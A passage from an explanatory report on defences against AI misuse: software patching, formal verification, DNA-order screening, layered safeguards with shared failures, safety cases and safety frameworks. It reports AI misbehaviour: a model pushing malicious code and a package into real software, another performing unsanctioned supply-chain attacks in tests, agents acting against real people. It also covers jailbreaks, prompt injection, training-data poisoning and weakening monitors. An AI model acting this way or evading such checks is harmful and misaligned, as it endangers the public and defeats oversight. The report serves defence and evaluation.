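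The patches covered PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. The owners of those servers may have to upgrade PHP first, which can break an old website, so the sites that most need the patch may be the slowest to get it.

AI is likely to make these races more common because it helps people find flaws faster. In November, NCSC chief Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than 1,000 security fixes in the previous month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A technician who spent ten minutes deciding whether each one mattered would need about a month of full-time work. Most organisations install fixes in bundles instead, but they still have to check that each bundle doesn't break anything.

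Even an organisation that patches promptly may be too late. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* therefore advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in. It also advises them to watch for unusual behaviour, plan their response and connect fewer systems to the internet.

### Proving that code is safe

Developers can also remove flaws before anyone exploits them. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote security proofs for 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that many programs reuse, so making one safer can protect many products.

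This method, formal verification, starts with a precise statement about the code, such as "this program never reads memory it should not". Claude writes a mathematical proof that the statement holds for every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. In some cases, Claude had to fix bugs in the library before it could complete the proof. People have done this work for years, but very slowly. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

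A proof guarantees only specific properties under specific conditions. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and their input is below a set size. It does not rule out other mistakes, such as letting a user open someone else's files. The fixes protect a product only after its maker installs the corrected library.

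### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who designs a gene on a computer needs a way to make it. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, while others make it on site with benchtop machines. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) calls DNA synthesis a choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material.

A supplier that screens its orders makes two checks, which *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes:

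1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It examines both the DNA and the protein that the DNA would produce, and flags close matches for further review.
2. The supplier checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose makes sense.

The customer check matters because a vaccine developer may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if someone else ordered it. *Beyond sequence similarity* points out that the software can also flag harmless sequences just because they come from a regulated organism.

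Screening tools are good at recognising known threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave developers of these tools a test set without revealing which sequences were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

AI-designed proteins are harder to recognise. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a Microsoft-led study published in Science, tested screening software on AI-designed variants of 72 dangerous proteins. The team worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool at first flagged only about 23% of the variants. After most of the software makers had updated their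 products, the average detection rate was 72%.

Those figures do not measure the size of the improvement, since the first describes one tool and the second is an average. More usefully, Wittmann and colleagues report that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. Missing a variant that does not work is less serious, because the protein would probably be harmless. But the predictions may be wrong, and confirming them would have meant making dangerous proteins.

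A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four updated tools on shorter pieces of DNA. Two could reliably detect pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and upgrades improved the other two. These tests show how well the software works when a supplier uses it, but Ticong notes that some suppliers do not screen orders at all.

### What the law requires

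On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a screening policy for federally funded research. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main requirements. Researchers who receive federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

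- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software that NIST has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

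The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future administration could change it. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, the policy also excludes the many benchtop machines already in use, although it encourages manufacturers to buy back or replace them. NIST has a lot to do in a short time and is not assured of enough funding.

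Congress is considering bills that would go further. One, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells to US customers to screen orders, as AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

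Screening coverage is still far from complete. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a 2030 target of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, without making DNA expensive or slow to obtain for legitimate researchers.

### How far to rely on these defences

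Downstream defences still work when an attacker runs an open-weight model in private. A patched server and a passkey also stop criminals who don't use AI, so they are worth the money even if AI adds less to crime than people fear.

These defences can also help when an AI developer's own controls fail. In the 2026 tests that reached real systems, a project's maintainer refused Mythos 5's malicious code, and a public software library removed the model's malicious package, though too late to prevent all the damage.

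The main weakness of these defences is slow and uneven adoption. A developer can update a classifier for all its customers at once, but each website owner has to install a patch separately. A small charity with an old website and no technician gets little protection from a patch it doesn't know about. In its announcement *Cyber chief*, the NCSC said that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed.

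Trusted access for defenders can help them find flaws early, but the public is still at risk until organisations install the fixes. It would therefore be a mistake for developers to drop their own safeguards just because better defences exist elsewhere.

### Who pays

Downstream defences shift costs away from AI developers. If a model helps criminals attack hospitals faster, the developer keeps the revenue while the hospitals pay for extra security staff. Developers can reply that hospitals should have fixed their old weaknesses anyway, since human attackers were already exploiting them. That is a fair answer for a forgotten password, but it is less convincing if AI leaves a hospital only a day to install patches when it used to have a month.

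Organisations will probably spend too little on these defences if left to themselves. Bengio and colleagues point out that the benefits are spread across society, so no single organisation has enough reason to pay for the defences. DNA suppliers are a clear example, because a supplier that screens carefully has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, although everyone benefits from the screening.

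A rule that covers every supplier would remove that disadvantage, which helps to explain why DNA manufacturers have supported one. In June 2026 their leaders signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, although other companies would have to do the screening.

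Britain has used liability to make banks invest in preventing fraud. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, and the developer of a model that wrote the scam pays nothing. Because the receiving bank pays half, it has a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

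Some AI companies contribute voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues mention a $2 million resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, and a $25 billion pledge by the OpenAI Foundation to causes that include technical work on resilience. Voluntary funding can stop when a company's priorities change, so it is a poor substitute for a lasting source. It would be reasonable to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and to have developers help pay for the extra work their models create.

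### Harms with no later checkpoint

Some harms never pass through a checkpoint, such as a login page or a DNA supplier, where they could be stopped. For example, a person can use an open-weight model at home to create a sexual image of a child. Websites may block the image if that person tries to share it, but they can't prevent its creation, which is already a serious harm.

Conversations have the same problem. If a chatbot encourages a distressed person to hurt themselves, the message reaches them without any further check. A pharmacist may catch a hospital AI assistant's mistake about a prescription, but nobody checks the answer when someone at home asks how many painkillers to take from a packet they already have.

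A government or company can also use AI for surveillance by profiling people from data it already holds. It does not need to break into anything, and those people may never find out. Privacy laws can restrict this, but only if someone enforces them, and a government may not enforce them against itself.

In biology, the checkpoint covers only people who need to obtain synthetic DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, warns that there are other ways to modify DNA and calls for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Those measures can reduce deaths after a pathogen is released, but they cannot prevent the release.

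## How controls combine and how well they have been tested

Every control described so far misses something, so organisations usually combine several, an approach security specialists call defence in depth. A bank might use a model trained to refuse to help with fraud, a classifier that screens requests and a cap on payments, hoping that one will catch what the others miss. How well this works depends more on whether the controls miss the same things than on how many there are.

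### Why a third layer may add almost nothing

Suppose that three controls each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their misses are unrelated, the share of attempts that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of each control's misses come from one weakness that all three share, such as a language that none of them handles well. Then 5% of attempts exploit that weakness and get past everything. Each control also misses about 5.3% of the other attempts for reasons of its own, so the total is:

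0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = about 0.05, or 5%

| Number of layers | Missed if failures are unrelated | Missed if half of each layer's failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

When the controls share the weakness, the second layer roughly halves the misses and later layers reduce them almost no further. Fixing the weakness in all three controls would cut the misses from 5% to about 0.014%, a far larger reduction than a fourth layer would bring.

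Attackers who can keep trying benefit even more from a shared weakness. Ten varied attempts would have about a 1% chance of getting past the three unrelated layers at least once, but a 40% chance of getting past the layers that share a weakness. An attacker who identifies the weakness can then use it every time.

Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that a safety technique that fails fairly often may deserve more research than a more reliable one, if its failures are unrelated to those of the techniques already in use. They compared seven ways of making models safer and tentatively concluded that many share weaknesses, but their comparison was theoretical.

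### AI checks that make the same mistakes

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured shared failures among checks on AI agents. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might propose, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One check used 174 fixed rules to look for patterns in an action's text, and the others used language models as judges.

Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. The rules missed 13.4%. The table compares how many actions two pairs of checks missed together with how many they would have missed if their failures were unrelated:

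| Pair of checks | Expected misses, of 560 | Actual misses, of 560 |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 6 | 29 |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 8 | 7 |

The second judge therefore added much less protection than expected from its score alone, while the rules added about as much as expected from multiplication. Using a judge from another company brought no clear improvement. Some of the overlap arose because some actions were hard for any judge to recognise, but Yang could not determine how much.

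Improving one check's score does not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rules missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. The fixed rules also missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions in a set of examples from areas they were not written for. No attacker was trying to evade the checks in this test, and someone who knew the rules could word an action so that no rule matched it.

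Models from different developers often make the same mistakes on ordinary questions too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model marked another's answers, it tended to accept mistakes it would have made itself.

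Adding a different type of AI judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, and found that the two made many of the same errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when allowed more computing effort.

### Other causes that layers share

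Shared training data could also give an attacker a way past several models. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data let attackers trigger unwanted behaviour later. If two developers collected the same malicious documents from the web, a model and the classifier checking it might both have the weakness.

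Layers can also depend on the same login. Suppose the online shop's refund cap, activity log and emergency stop are separate programs, but one administrator account controls them all. Someone who steals that account's password can remove all three, and a careless administrator could do so by accident. The shop could require a second person to approve changes to the cap, and could store the log where the administrator cannot delete it.

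A missing fact can cause very different checks to fail. If a patient's penicillin allergy isn't recorded, both the prescribing software and the pharmacist can miss it. Another reviewer helps only if that person has another source of information, such as a conversation with the patient.

People may also remove several layers at once because the protections make a system less useful. If each check slows an agent down, a manager facing a deadline may switch them all off. Dung and Mai include this kind of pressure among the weaknesses that safety techniques may share.

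### Testing the layers together

Even accurate measurements of each layer may not predict how the whole system behaves, because one layer can change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around two small, older models and attacked the safeguards separately and together. Estimates based on the separate tests were too optimistic. In one test, the full system refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with an estimated 60%. More attacks also got through than estimated, wherever the data were good enough to compare.

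False alarms usually add up when an organisation adds more checks, because any one check can block a request. If three unrelated checks each flag 1% of harmless requests, together they flag almost 3%. Checks that tend to flag the same requests produce fewer false alarms in total, but they may also miss the same attacks. An organisation therefore has to measure both false alarms and missed attacks on the complete system, and repeat the test when it changes a check.

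The test also has to include what happens after a control flags an action. One of the judges in Yang's study often referred actions to human review instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they did not. The lower figure is right only if a person reviews the referrals in time and decides correctly.

### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence by how directly they can show that a control prevents harm in use:

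| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial in live service | How much a control reduces common errors | Its effect on rare harms |
| Same model with and without the control | How much the control helps against particular attacks or faults | Whether the result holds for others |
| Independent red-teaming, in which outsiders attack the system | That a weakness exists, and how hard it was to find | How many weaknesses remain |
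| Incident records | How a failure happened | How many failures went unnoticed |
| Expert surveys | Which measures informed people support | Whether those measures work |

A randomised trial would be a good way to test controls against many malfunctions. Suppose Duke added a new check to a random half of 80,000 tasks. If one task in a thousand normally went wrong and the check halved that rate, the hospital could expect about 40 errors without the check and 20 with it. That difference would probably be large enough to detect, provided someone looked for errors equally hard in both halves.

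The same design would fail for rare misuse. If 10 exchanges in 10 million were harmful, each half would contain about five, too few to judge a control. Leaving half the users without a safeguard against weapons could also be irresponsible. Developers have to rely on staged attacks instead.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found that an automated attack succeeded 74% of the time against one of their unprotected models, but only 3% of the time after they added a classifier. A second kind of attack, with one-thirtieth of the search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier. The classifier helped, but anyone who had seen only the first result would have overestimated it.

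Independent testers do not always test the product that customers will use. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran before the model's release. The institute turned off the model's cybersecurity classifiers to see what the model would attempt without them. The results are useful evidence about the model, but to measure how much protection the classifiers add, the institute would have to repeat the tests with them on.

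A single incident can reveal a missing control, as AISI found when its own agents acted against real people. Collections of incidents are harder to interpret. The public AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on news reports, which over-represent dramatic failures. It also has no count of how often people used each system without trouble, so a rise in reports may reflect more use or more press attention.

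In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society gave their views on 50 safety practices. On average, 98% agreed that leading developers should carry out a group of measures including red-teaming, outside audits and safety restrictions on how people use models. Such agreement helps decide what to try first, but it does not measure how much harm each measure prevents, and experts who read the same research may share the same mistakes.

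### A safety case for misuse

A safety case combines evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. The first is an argument that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. The second is an argument that safeguards reduce the risk enough even though the model has that ability.

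Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, worked out the second kind for an imaginary AI assistant. They considered novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The basic calculation is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Safeguards reduce the chance that misuse succeeds by making it take longer, so more people give up. To estimate the delay, the developer pays a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests and records how long this takes. Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer lets them continue but adds time for each ban they would have received. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

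Suppose that 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and that a tenth of those who finish the work succeed:

| Situation | Weeks of work needed | People who finish | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 40 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 25 | 4 | 0.4 |

The safeguards add 15 weeks to the work, perhaps 12 for finding jailbreaks and three for replacing banned accounts. They reduce the assistant's contribution from 1.8 extra successes a year to 0.2. But if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on everything, the safeguards add only the three weeks for replacing accounts. The work then takes 13 weeks, and if 15 people finish it, the assistant contributes 1.3 extra successes a year.

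The developer therefore has to keep testing after release and respond quickly. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk crossed the acceptable limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that repaired its safeguards or restricted access within one month would keep the risk below the limit. The one-month deadline was arbitrary and would be much too long for an attack that takes a few days.

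Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody has a good count of attempts, and experts have to estimate how long people would persist. The red team also has to be at least as capable as real attackers. Even so, writing the case down lets an outsider find a doubtful number and calculate how much the conclusion depends on it, which is hard to do with a general claim that the safeguards are strong.

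### Whether safeguards are improving

In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* concluded that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs" (quoted in Dung and Mai). The November update found that models had become better at resisting prompt injection, but attackers given ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, according to developers' own figures. The same defence would seem much safer if judged on single attempts, because it would stop about 93% of them, assuming each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

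The 2026 edition reached a similar judgement. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks were succeeding less often but that progress against the worst cases had been slow. They also called for more evidence on how well safeguards work for different groups of users, including small and medium-sized businesses.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving AI systems were weakening. Developers often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. If that written reasoning becomes less informative, every monitor that relies on it gets worse at once. The finding concerns monitoring, so it does not contradict the evidence that models have become harder to trick.

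### What developers promise and what they do

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy describing how they will test for and control severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

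Deployment measures belong to a category called risk treatment, which also covers security and other assurance. The median score in this category was 21%, and scores ranged from 5% for xAI to 41% for Anthropic. Developers often promised to develop protections later, or said only that they "may consider" an action. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero on internal audit.

The criteria were deliberately demanding, and a young industry would be unlikely to meet them all. But a company that matched the best existing commitment among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since the review. The reviewers work for SaferAI, which helped the Emirati company G42 write one of the frameworks scored.

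These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's framework promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that usually reports them. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best at marking AI-generated content and worst at securing model weights.

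Outsiders still have little evidence for checking how well these controls work. According to Bengio and colleagues, an analysis of 20 organisations found that few systematically compared their documented controls with real outcomes. Even leading companies often had no system for linking incidents to their safety documents. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, which encourages compliance but may also lead developers to make vaguer commitments.

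### Results that nobody publishes

Companies also decide which of their test results to publish. Suppose a control stops 80% of attacks on average, and a company tests it ten times with 20 attacks each time. There is about an even chance that the control will stop 19 or more attacks in at least one test. If the company publishes only that test, readers will think the control stops at least 95% of attacks, even though the published result is accurate.

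Academic researchers may have the opposite incentive, because a paper that breaks a well-known defence attracts more attention than one that fails to break it. Companies may need to keep the details of a weakness secret, but they could publish how many tests they ran and the overall results.

It would help if the company registered a test in advance, stating what it planned to measure and what would count as a failure, and then reported the result whatever it was. Yang registered part of the analysis, reported that a planned test had failed and disclosed seven withdrawn conclusions. Yang also disclosed that 50 of 112 batches of questions had been answered by a version of one model that had not been requested. Without that disclosure, readers could not have known which model the results described.

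### Attackers who go elsewhere

A control can reduce misuse of one product without reducing harm. If a developer tightens its safeguards and 60 of its 100 malicious users leave, its records will show a 60% improvement. But if all 60 find another model that works just as well, their victims are no safer.

The open-weight models that attackers could use instead are getting closer to the best closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Attackers can also choose a closed model with weaker safeguards, since FAR.AI's comparison found very large differences between companies' safeguards.

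Attackers who move to another system may have to learn how it works, rent computers or accept worse results, and some will give up. A fair estimate of a safeguard's benefit would count those who give up and the extra time the others need, but it would not assume that everyone who disappears from one company's logs has been stopped.

A safety case for an assistant can look stronger when better alternatives become available. In the earlier example, the guarded assistant raised the expected number of successes from 0.2 to 0.4 a year. Suppose that a free model now lets people finish the same work in 25 weeks. There would be 0.4 successes without the assistant, so it would appear to add nothing, although the total risk had doubled. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that each release of an open-weight model may add only a little risk, but the additions can accumulate. To find out whether people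 are safer, investigators also have to count the harm at banks, hospitals and other places where it occurs, whichever model the attackers used.
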